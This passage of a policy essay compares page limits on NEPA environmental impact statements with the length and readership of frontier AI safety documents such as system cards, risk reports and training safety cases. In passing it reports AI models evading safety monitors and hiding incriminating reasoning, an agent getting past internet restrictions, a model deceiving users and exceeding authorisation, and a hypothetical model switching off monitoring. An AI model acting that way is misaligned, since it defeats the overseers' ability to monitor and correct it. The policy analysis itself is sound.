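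The December law sends NEPA suits directly to the federal appeals courts and, in the Senate's text, allows them only from people who can show direct harm and who raised their objections in detailed comments. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a lawyer's memo against the bill, argues that the bill's rules on court review leave NEPA unenforceable. Cox, Castle & Nicholson, a firm that welcomes the certainty for developers, expects challengers to rely more on other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, which can still stop a project.

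If that is right, agencies now have much less reason to pad their statements, so a page limit has less padding to prevent. They also have somewhat less reason to include material that courts would once have required.

The requirement for detailed comments could make long statements more of a burden on the public. The planner may now have to find the flaw in a 1,000-page draft within the comment period or lose the right to raise it in court. Cox, Castle & Nicholson advises developers to expect earlier and more detailed comments. Agencies have to deal with those comments, and CEQ found that comments and replies accounted for most of the growth between draft and final statements. So the law could lengthen final documents, or more likely their appendices.

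### Lost information

House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2023) objected that "arbitrary page limits" would restrict how much information agencies could report. This was the most serious warning, because the law exists to produce information, but the warning remains the least tested. Testing it would mean comparing statements on similar projects from before and after the limit and listing what the later ones left out.

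In the Clean Air Task Force's figures, 35% of statements ran past 300 pages, so the limit evidently did not stop those agencies from including what they wanted. In the other 65%, some agencies may have had no more to say, some may have moved material to an appendix, and some may have left it out. A word count of the main text does not show which of these happened.

The page limit may turn out to be a minor cause of lost information. Agencies no longer have to publish drafts, and since *Seven County* they can leave out the effects of separate projects. EPA's proposal would narrow the scope of its reviews, make drafts optional and cap the pages in one rule. If an impact statement in 2028 omits the oil wells that a railway will serve, the agency will probably have left them out on legal grounds, and would have done so even without a page limit.

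Certification could have helped researchers here if it had required officials to name the topics they shortened or dropped to meet the limit. An outsider could then have compared the list with the public comments and judged whether any of those topics were important. The 2025 certificate requires only a general assurance that none of the omissions mattered.

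## How long frontier AI safety submissions are, and who has to read them

Frontier AI developers have no page limit, so the length of a system card depends on what they choose to include. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its cards as PDFs with numbered pages, so they are the easiest to measure.

### Page counts since late 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is 194 pages long. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) is 212. Secondary sources put four earlier cards at about 150 pages for Opus 4.5 (the blog dave-engineer, 2025), 212 for Opus 4.6 (ypyl, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026), 232 for Opus 4.7 (All Things How, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*), and 244 for Mythos Preview (a critic on the news aggregator Feedbagel). The June card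 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) contains about 517,000 characters, which would fill roughly 285 pages at the density of the July and September cards.

| Claude model | Date of card | Printed pages | 500-word pages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 150 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 | – |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 | – |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 | – |
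| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | about 285 (estimate) | 170 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 194 | 115 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 | 130 |

The last column divides the character counts of the three newest cards by six, roughly the length of an English word plus a space, and then by 500, the number of words in CEQ's regulatory page. The results are probably a little high because the character counts include tables, chart labels and contents lists.

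The cards nearly doubled in length in seven months and then became shorter. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so its card could rely on tests of the earlier model. That doesn't explain the length of the September card, because Fable 5.1 was the most capable model Anthropic had released. The September card may be shorter because it could refer to the new risk report Anthropic had published in August, but this is a guess.

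All of these cards are shorter than the median impact statement in CEQ's count (447 pages). At 500 words per page, the two newest would fit within the ordinary NEPA limit, and the June card within the limit for complex projects.

OpenAI's card for its GPT-6 Astra model (OpenAI, 2026) is a web page, so it has no pages to count. It has also grown since Astra's release on 3 September, so someone who read the whole card that day has not read the current version. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another on a product called dots. OpenAI also revised some of its alignment tests, left a note in the main text, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

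### What fills the pages

Anthropic's contents lists give each section's starting page, so a reader can work out how much space each subject takes. The table compares the two newest cards with the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Subject | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Catastrophic risk | 25 | 23 | 31 |
| Cyber capabilities and safeguards | 14 | 16 | 14 |
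| Harmful requests and misuse of agents | 16 | 27 | 31 |
| Alignment and honesty | 74 | 41 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 29 | 27 |
| General capabilities | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| Appendix | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total pages | 147 | 194 | 212 |

Between the Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.1 cards, the material on general capabilities and model welfare grew by 58 pages, while the material on alignment and honesty shrank by 25. Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and model welfare concerns whether the model might have experiences that matter morally.

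Much of the growth therefore has little to do with whether the model is safe enough to release. General capabilities affect risk, since a model that writes better software can also write better malware, but most of the capabilities chapter reports scores on tasks such as mathematics, web searches and office work. A reader interested only in safety could skip the chapters on capabilities and welfare, leaving about 107 pages of the Opus 5 card and 125 of the Fable 5.1 card, plus the front matter.

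Most of the remaining pages report tests. In the Opus 5 card, the sections that explain how Anthropic got from its results to its conclusions about catastrophic risk take up about nine pages, or 5% of the document, by a rough count from the contents list. These sections summarise the findings, give the conclusions on biological weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research, and update the assessment of alignment risk. Some of the argument also appears alongside the test results.

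The appendices of environmental impact statements had a median length of 423 pages, and Anthropic's are far shorter. Anthropic's appendices list websites it blocked during tests, questions it asked in welfare interviews, and similar details. The body of a card has no page limit, so Anthropic has no reason to move material from it into an appendix.

Part of the argument is nevertheless in another document. Anthropic's cards mainly explain how each new model changes the company's latest risk report, which it publishes less often. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". In September, it raised the rating to "low" because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It referred readers to the August risk report, published in redacted form, for the discussion. As with tiered environmental review, anyone who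 wants to check the rating has to read both documents.

The second document sometimes comes out after the first. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company published its separate report on the model's sabotage risk on 10 February, at least four days after the card.

An accurate summary can spare readers some of this work. The executive summary of the June card first described alignment risk as "low", while the body called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June, about two weeks after release. The mistake overstated Anthropic's estimate of the risk, which is better than understating it, but someone who read only the summary could not have noticed it.

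OpenAI opens the Astra card with an overview of about 1,000 words, which it also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). Most people could read it in four or five minutes. Its seven points are mostly favourable to the model, but the fifth reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written chain of reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, and under adversarial testing it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Putting that finding so near the front suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than reassure readers.

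### What the laws and codes ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Aesop Academy (2026) says its central requirement is an annual public framework explaining how a large developer identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risks. The act also requires a public transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

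The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to write a Model Report before putting such a model on the European market. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the public normally sees at most a summary.

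The Model Report is the closest current equivalent to a licensing submission, though the AI Office does not license models. It also needs regular maintenance. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if connecting the model to new tools increases the risk.

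New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, resembles the California law. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Auditors would be a new kind of reader for these documents, because developers would have to give them enough information and time to complete the audit.

None of these laws and codes appears to set a maximum length, but all of them add to the number of documents. Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and the EU, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, risk reports and system cards. OpenAI announced a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), but kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal rules. The new framework covers released models and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some models that only OpenAI's staff use.

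The number may rise again if Congress acts. In September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, with support for state laws in the meantime, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could agree on a common format for safety submissions, which would make them easier to compare, whatever their length.

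### Safety cases before training

Most of these documents accompany a release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got past its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

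OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case but calls that standard an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

According to the Chinese financial journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a safety case to explain how training discourages misbehaviour, how the company isolates the model from the outside world, and how it monitors the model during training. Someone other than its writers then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist,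 any one of whom can veto the run.

Those leaders are a much better audience than a system card gets, because they read the argument before the decision and can stop the project. But they are very busy, and a safety case of 150 regulatory pages would take each of them five hours, not counting the dissent report or the team's reply. The dissenter would need longer, because finding the weak step in an argument takes more effort than following it.

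The case also has to stay up to date. If OpenAI discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, it must activate a plan to pause every affected training run. To do this quickly, the company has to find which claims depended on the part that failed, which is easier in a well-organised case than in a long narrative report.

Bu mentions no limit on length, and describes less public access than a system card gives. Oversight bodies inside OpenAI could read the safety cases, and auditors would have enough access to check them, while the public would get the findings of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirmed that the company had introduced safety cases and acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow releases.

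### Who reads them, and how soon

Inside a company, only a few people have to read the analysis before release. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model changes the risk assessment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Google DeepMind's policy names several internal councils that would review the company's response when a model reaches a warning level, according to the 2025 comparison *All the labs AI safety plans*.

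These reviewers can stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. Outsiders could not have contributed to that decision by reading a system card, because developers publish the card when they release the model.

Some outsiders see the model earlier. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined Mythos 5.1, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 for hacking skills and alignment. But they mainly run their own tests, and Anthropic reports the results in its card. An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal records could check much more. OpenAI has committed to bringing in such assessors, but on 9 October it was still finalising the contracts, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers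 after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The public gets no time to read before release. The Opus 4.7 card and the overview of the Astra card each came out on the same day as the model. The county planner, who has 45 days, is better off than any of these readers, even though her document is probably longer.

Outside readers have to keep up with frequent releases. Anthropic published five system cards between 28 May and 1 September 2026, or about one every 24 days, starting with its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and including its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. The Opus 5.5 card followed later in September. At 250 words a minute, the Opus 5 card would take almost four hours to read, and the June card almost six. Someone whose job is to follow Anthropic can manage that, but it is harder for a journalist, a legislator's aide or an academic who also has to read what OpenAI, Google and others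 publish.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of most major cards, is probably as close to a regular reader as these documents have. His *Claude Opus 5* (thezvi) discussed that model's card within three days of the model's release. The Opus 4.6 card took him at least three posts on successive days. In the second, *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi), he agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that the process behind it "is breaking down". By the end of September he was complaining that the release cycle had become too fast. His difficulty seems to come as much from the frequency of the cards as from their length.

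The people who write these submissions are short of time too. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay on 3 October saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he thinks OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care. Hurried authors tend to write long documents, because they can paste in a result much faster than they can decide whether it matters.

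### What readers say about length

The critic on Feedbagel called the Mythos Preview card "whoppingly inefficient" and complained that only seven of its 244 pages dealt with the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Those seven pages never mentioned fuzzers, the standard tools for finding software bugs by feeding programs random input. A shorter card would not have fixed the problem, because the critic wanted more on that subject and less on everything else. The Alaska pipeline statements had the same imbalance in 1976.

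The blogger kingjinsight defends the length of the Opus 4.7 card, arguing that it covers nine separate kinds of risk or capability, each with its own methods and outside checks. In the blogger's view, any of the nine could have been a paper, but combining them lets a reader see the full picture. That is a fair reason for a long document, though it mainly helps the few people who want to read about all nine.

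Jankowski claims in *The model card as governance document* that almost no one reads model cards, and that customers who use a frontier model rarely get past the first page. This sounds plausible, but Jankowski gives no figures. Jankowski also expects readership to rise as regulators begin to rely on the cards.

Researchers who study the documents are less concerned about their length. Samadi, in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, examined cards and related documents from five developers and judged whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a test to a risk rating to the release decision. The weaker documents discuss safety fluently but don't connect what they say to the evidence. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 paper, argues that the checklists and risk frameworks behind much evaluation reporting are mentally taxing and make teams repeat work. It proposes a standard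 format that can present the same evidence differently to readers with different needs.

These are the opinions of a few specialists, most of whom read such documents for a living. Nobody appears to have tested what ordinary readers understand from a system card, as researchers did with one page about Hickory Creek.

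## Whether the environmental record applies to AI safety submissions

With so little direct evidence about how people read system cards, anyone who wants to limit their length has to argue from documents with a longer history. The environmental record suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Length defeats scrutiny, because the people who should check a decision can't get through the document that justifies it.
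2. Authors lengthen documents for reasons that do not help readers.
3. A binding limit makes the documents shorter.
4. Shortening a document keeps what matters in it.

If these premises also hold for AI safety submissions, a binding page limit would make frontier developers easier to check. But the evidence for them is uneven, and a premise that holds for a highway agency may not hold for an AI company.

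Environmental impact statements and AI safety submissions have a good deal in common. Specialists write both, mostly for non-specialists. The organisation behind the document usually wants the project to go ahead, and it decides how much other people have to read. Both can also give too little space to the most important question, as critics complained about the Alaska pipeline statements and the Mythos Preview card.

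### Whether length defeats scrutiny

The environmental evidence on this point is mostly indirect. The Hickory Creek students had trouble with a single page, which shows that length is only one barrier. A British military case shows more fully how a long safety document can fail.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer to write the aircraft's safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

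Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, described what went wrong with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturer handed it over as complete with 40% of the risks not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not cover the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

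Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, starting with length. He thought them too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". The cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He recommended that safety cases be succinct, home-grown (written in-house), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (SHAPED).

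Length probably made the open risks easier to miss, but other failures contributed. The ministry's project team did not read the contractor's reports carefully, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Many of those involved also assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. With the same assumption, the same authors could have missed the same pipe in a 50-page document, but they could not easily have hidden that two in five risks were still open.

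People who work with safety cases in other industries make similar complaints. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, Lord Cullen's inquiry heard that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic and that operators wrote them mainly to satisfy regulations. In June 2026 about 30 senior practitioners met to discuss Britain's hazardous industries. *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, the Hazards Forum's account of the meeting, reports that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

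These are the judgements of experienced people, and hardly anyone has measured the effect. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence on whether safety cases of any length work as a tool for regulators.

Whether length is a problem for AI documents depends on the reader. A specialist reviewer such as Zvi Mowshowitz can handle a long document, but length is a bigger problem for the executive who has to approve a training run, and for a legislator's aide who has an afternoon to decide whether a company's account is credible.

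### Why authors write more than readers need

Lawyers usually blame long environmental impact statements on lawsuits. That explanation does not apply to system cards, because opponents of an AI model have no equivalent of a NEPA suit that would let a judge cancel the release for inadequate analysis. But other motives for writing too much do not depend on lawsuits.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) offers an explanation that applies more widely. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, studied how the Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires the agency to consider every comment it receives but sets no limit on length, and commenters pay nothing for the agency's time. A well-funded company therefore has little reason to be brief and may gain from sending everything it has.

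As the file grows, environmental groups with small budgets find it harder to keep up. Their costs rise, and they gain less from taking part because disputes about technical details are hard to explain to donors. Some drop out, leaving the agency with a large amount of material from one side, which can also threaten to sue. Wagner calls this "information capture". It can happen without bribes or promises of jobs, even when officials are determined to resist and the company doesn't intend to overwhelm anyone. She blames "filter failure", a phrase from a speech by Clay Shirky, meaning that nothing in the process makes senders sort their material before they pass it on.

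Wagner's account only partly fits AI. American regulators do not license frontier models, so a developer usually has no pending decision to dominate. The European Union's AI Office, which receives Model Reports, is closer to the overstretched agency she describes. As in her account, a developer that publishes a 200-page card bears none of the burden of reading it, and independent researchers, journalists and small non-profits are the most likely to give up. She also explains why length can favour the author without bad faith, which matters because there is no good evidence that AI companies pad their documents deliberately.

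System cards seem to grow for reasons other than defensive writing, such as haste and added chapters on general capabilities and model welfare. Customers and researchers may want those chapters, so it would be unfair to call them padding. A page limit meant to curb defensive writing would therefore not address these causes, though it might still shorten the documents.

Wagner recommended page limits on comments, modelled on those of the appeals courts. She expected that agencies would have to find the right length by experiment, and warned that people would still be tempted to fill the permitted pages with "highly specialized and undigested information". She also wanted judges to send back rules so obscure that an environmental lawyer, or even a law student, could not understand most of the agency's explanation in a few hours.

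### Limits that someone can enforce

There is no penalty for exceeding the 2023 page limit on environmental impact statements, and energy statements have become only somewhat shorter since. Limits on two other documents have someone to enforce them.

Federal appeals courts limit the length of briefs, the written arguments each side submits. In 2016 they switched from page limits to word limits, and the cap on a request for rehearing went from 15 pages to 3,900 words, according to a notice from the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston. Under the rules, as published on Counsel Stack, headings, footnotes and quotations count toward the limit, but tables of contents and addenda do not.

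Under Rule 25, in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. General Provisions (Rules 25-48)*, a clerk "must not refuse" a filing solely because it is not in the proper form, so a clerk cannot turn away a brief just for being too long. The judges must accept a brief that complies with the rules, and they may accept a longer one. The people who decide whether to allow extra pages are therefore the ones who will have to read them. Under CEQ's 2020 regulation, by contrast, the official who could approve a longer statement worked for the agency that wrote it.

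Wagner recounts two stories about how page limits affect authors, from interviews by Cary Coglianese, who studied lawsuits over EPA rules. A trade association's proposals and comments filled about a foot and a half of shelf, and its lawyers cut their case to 100 pages for the court. This removed many issues, including some on which the association's representative admitted "we were just whining". A second lawyer thought his side had lost partly because its brief, despite the limit, still contained so many technical points that a simple, strong one was obscured. These are only two recollections, but they are among the few first-hand accounts of what people cut.

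Short briefs are also safer than short safety submissions. The opposing side files its own brief and will point out what the first one omitted, and judges can consult the court record that both sides cite. An AI developer has no opponent with equal access to the evidence, most of which stays inside the company.

A share prospectus is a closer match, because a company writes it about something it wants to sell. Since 5 June 2026, the European Union has limited share prospectuses to 300 A4 pages when printed, in an easily readable layout (Freshfields (2024) describes the wording, and Houthoff's *EU Listing Act* (2026) the timetable). The law firm FIN LAW says the aim is to reduce an "information overload" that had made many prospectuses "virtually unreadable". Mondaq's *MFSA Circular on Amendments to the Prospectus Regulation and Market Abuse Regulation* reports from Malta's financial regulator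 that the reform also fixes the order of the contents and the form of the summary. A national regulator has to approve a prospectus before the company publishes it, and can object to its length at that stage.

The length limit does not apply when a company offers its shares at the same time in a country outside the EU and prepares a prospectus there. This exemption exists because American institutional investors may expect a company's managers to discuss what drove its results, and Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that this can push a prospectus past 300 pages. Some of the biggest and longest prospectuses may therefore be exempt. A limit on AI submissions would raise the same difficulty, because developers release the same model in many countries and would ask not to write a separate short document for one of them.

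No results are available yet because the EU prospectus limit has applied for only about half a year. Matheson's *Listing Act amendments to EU prospectus rules* described the detailed format rules as not yet in force. The EU's securities regulator had recommended that, until they were, companies follow the version the European Commission had adopted.

| Document | Who can stop an over-long one | Who can point out what is missing |
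|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | Nobody, before publication | Other agencies and opponents, in comments and lawsuits |
| Federal appellate brief | The judges who will read it | The opposing side |
| EU share prospectus | The regulator that approves it | The regulator, and investors' analysts in part |
| AI system card | Nobody, and it has no limit | Outside testers, in part |

Regulators who know safety cases well have so far asked for brevity without setting a page limit. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that safety cases become documents for the operator's own use again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The review also aimed to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper, which was a further reason to dislike long documents. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that the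 Office for Nuclear Regulation had replaced two guides for its inspectors with a single simpler one. Neither the announcement nor Haddon-Cave's six principles include a page limit.

Asking for brevity does not seem to have been enough. The British government accepted 80 of the Nimrod Review's 84 recommendations, including slimmer safety cases, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority. No page counts seem to exist to show whether military safety cases became shorter. In the offshore and nuclear industries, which the recommendations did not cover, experts were still making the same complaints 17 years later. This resembles CEQ's experience with page limits that applied only "normally", and it gives some support to a firm limit. But nobody has tried a firm limit on safety cases, so the premise that one would shorten them rests on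 evidence from other kinds of documents.

### Where developers differ from agencies

The most important difference is that agencies and AI developers have opposite incentives about what to include. An agency that fears lawsuits tends to include too much, and a page limit counteracts that. A developer is describing a product it hopes to sell and has less to fear from omitting an embarrassing result than from including it, so a page limit would strengthen its incentive to leave things out.

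An American agency must take responsibility for an impact statement written by a project's sponsor, but no agency does so for a system card. In the Nimrod case, the manufacturer wrote the analysis and the customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session. That is a closer warning for AI than anything in the environmental record, because it shows that an outside signature gives little assurance if the person signing has not read the document.

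AI documents also contain material that developers should not publish. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could help someone make one, and a description of security controls could help someone steal the model. Developers therefore write a full version for themselves or a regulator and a redacted one for everyone else. Impact statements contain some secrets too, but the public can usually read the main analysis. Wagner counts secrecy as another information cost, because readers cannot check a claim without seeing the evidence. A page limit would not reduce this secrecy, and if it applied to the public version, outsiders might not be able to tell whether a test was left out because it was dangerous to publish, inconvenient for the developer, or too long.

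American law might also treat the public version differently. Wagner thought a free-speech challenge to page limits on formal filings with an agency was conceivable but unlikely to succeed, since courts also limit the length of briefs. A law limiting how much a company could publish about its own product on its own website would probably be harder to justify.

Models also change much faster than dams or highways. A highway statement may take four years to write and describe a road that will last for fifty, whereas Anthropic published a new system card every few weeks last summer. This makes short documents more valuable, because each one must be read quickly and kept up to date. According to Hazards Forum, operators are reluctant to revise very long safety cases because doing so reopens questions they had already settled. A developer with a 300-page safety case might likewise put off updating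 it when the model gains a new ability.

Speed also leaves less time for editing. Shortening a document well requires deciding what matters, which rushed authors skip. If they have to meet a firm limit three days before a launch, they could make hasty cuts or move a whole chapter into an appendix.

Researchers studying the 2023 law must wait years for slow environmental reviews to finish. A regulator could compare a dozen AI submissions from before and after a page limit within a year or so, if it kept the earlier ones and knew what to measure.

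### AI tools and the cost of a page

AI tools can now write and summarise long documents, which changes how much work length creates for authors and readers. The effect on authors is easier to estimate. If losing in court would mean a two-year delay, a week spent writing a doubtful section is worthwhile for the official only if it lowers the chance of losing by at least about one percentage point. If an AI tool lets her finish the section in a day, the threshold falls to about 0.2 points. Sections with a fifth of the legal value then become worth adding, even though they are no more useful to the public than before.

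The same holds for developers, though their motive is usually haste rather than fear. A model can turn a table of results into three readable pages in a few seconds. This is an extreme form of Wagner's filter failure, because authors no longer have to spend time on a page before asking someone to read it.

The British review encourages the nuclear industry to use AI as much as it can as a tool for its safety experts. *A catalyst for change*, a consultancy's article in Nuclear Engineering International, argues that AI can speed up safety management. Neither measured how AI affects the length of the documents.

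The tools help readers with some parts of the job. The county planner could ask a model to find every passage in a 1,000-page draft that mentions her county's wells, and an auditor could ask for every test in which the behaviour of the model under review got worse. Such searches make it harder to hide information in an appendix. If they work reliably, the first premise is much weaker, because a long document need not be hard to search.

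Searching a document does not check its argument, though. Neither a search nor a summary can recover what the developer left out, such as an unreported test. The tool may also miss the assumption on which the conclusion depends, and someone who has not read the document will not notice. System cards pose a further problem, because the most capable tools come from the companies under examination. Someone who asks Claude to summarise Anthropic's card on Claude's honesty is relying on the model they want to check. They could use a rival's model, but the rival has its own interests.

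An accountable person can also delegate only so much. An executive who can veto a training run has to understand the reasons well enough to answer for the decision, so a short argument still matters to them, however easy summaries become to produce.

On balance, AI tools seem to strengthen the case for limiting the length of a submission's central argument and weaken the case for limiting the length of its supporting evidence. This judgement is based on incentives, and nobody appears to have compared how well people check long documents with and without these tools.

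### What a developer might leave out

Suppose a developer finds that in 4 of 1,000 test runs its model tried to switch off a monitoring system. The team suspects a flaw in the test. With no limit on length, the easiest course is to add a paragraph about it. With a limit, someone has to decide whether the result deserves the space, and that person works for a company that wants to launch the model next week. If the result is left out and a journalist learns of it a year later, the company can reply that the page limit forced it to set priorities. It could even borrow the wording of the Interior Department's certificate, which gives a general assurance that no omission mattered.

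This objection is more serious for AI than for environmental statements. People can count the salmon in a river without the agency's permission, but they need the developer's permission to see the records of those 1,000 runs, which are on its servers. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, described the "apologetic safety case", whose authors leave out uncomfortable truths to avoid an expensive redesign. A page limit gives them a respectable reason to leave those truths out.

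Another part of the objection would apply even to honest developers, because nobody knows in advance which small findings matter. The Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm because they had become normal, and an author with limited space would have left them out. Long documents keep odd details by default, and an outsider may later recognise a pattern that the author missed.

Lack of space is rarely the real reason for an omission. Reporting the four runs, with the team's doubts about the test, would take about 40 words. The Fable 5.1 card had 40 pages on general capabilities, so a developer that kept its mathematics scores but dropped the finding could not credibly blame the limit. In the Nimrod case, the manufacturer had no length limit and wrote at great length, but still left out the missing fire protection. Readers of a long document may also assume that it includes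 everything important.

The reply is stronger if the limit covers only the argument and the developer must still disclose the evidence. Lord Cullen thought it enough for a safety case to point to the methods used and to where the details could be found. But Kelly warned about this arrangement, describing safety cases whose authors claim to have dealt with every hazard and refer the reader to a log that turns out to be less clear-cut. Referring readers to the details helps only if the short text also states what is still unresolved.

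Two York academics, including Kelly, proposed a way to encourage that. They wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to identify the areas that still needed work. Haddon-Cave went further and suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", one of the four recommendations the government rejected. An author who has to list the open risks can still omit one, but can't fill the document with reasons for confidence and treat the job as done.

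Rules outside the submission are also needed to stop developers from using a page limit as an excuse for omitting adverse findings. A company that sells shares remains responsible for a misleading prospectus, whatever its length, and a lawyer who omits an awkward fact can expect the other side to raise it. If a developer had a separate duty to report adverse findings, it could not blame a lack of space for leaving them out. Enforcing that duty would require someone with access to the company's records, who could discover findings it had not reported.

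The objection therefore seems decisive against a limit on everything a developer discloses, and strong against any limit that a government adopts without also creating a duty to report and a way to check. It is much weaker against a limit on the main argument, though the ambiguous result is still hard to handle there. If the team sincerely believes that the test was faulty, it may decide that the four runs were not an adverse finding, and the reader will then learn of them only if an outside assessor sees the logs and disagrees.

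## Drafting a length limit for a safety submission

A limit on only the main argument is least open to the objection that a cap encourages omissions. A drafter still has to write it as a rule and check that it works better than the alternatives, which is easier with a real document to test them on.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) suits the purpose because it keeps most of its evidence in one section and most of its conclusions in others. Anthropic considers whether the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with the company's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by skewing safety research or planting flaws in code. It separately assesses the risk that the model would attempt this and the risk that an attempt would succeed, then applies the results to six specific ways the harm could happen. It concludes that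 the overall risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models.

### What the words are for

The update is about 60 printed pages long. At six characters to a word, it has about 25,000 words, or 50 regulatory pages, and would take 100 minutes to read. NEPA's ordinary limit of 150 pages is three times that length. Even Anthropic's August risk report, which has 186 printed pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), would be only about 155 regulatory pages at the same density. Copying NEPA's limit would therefore change very little.

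The table assigns each section of the April update to one use, based on its heading and starting page, and converts pages to words at the average of about 417 words per page. Many sections have more than one use, so the shares are rough.

| Use | Printed pages | Words | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety argument | 21 | 8,750 | 35% | Threat model, background reasoning, overall assessments, the six pathways |
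| Evidence | 23 | 9,600 | 38% | Results on training, capabilities, alignment and monitoring |
| Method | 9.5 | 3,950 | 16% | How Anthropic trains, monitors and secures its models |
| Repetition | 3.5 | 1,450 | 6% | Introduction, overview, two interim conclusions |
| Changelog and contents | 3 | 1,250 | 5% | |

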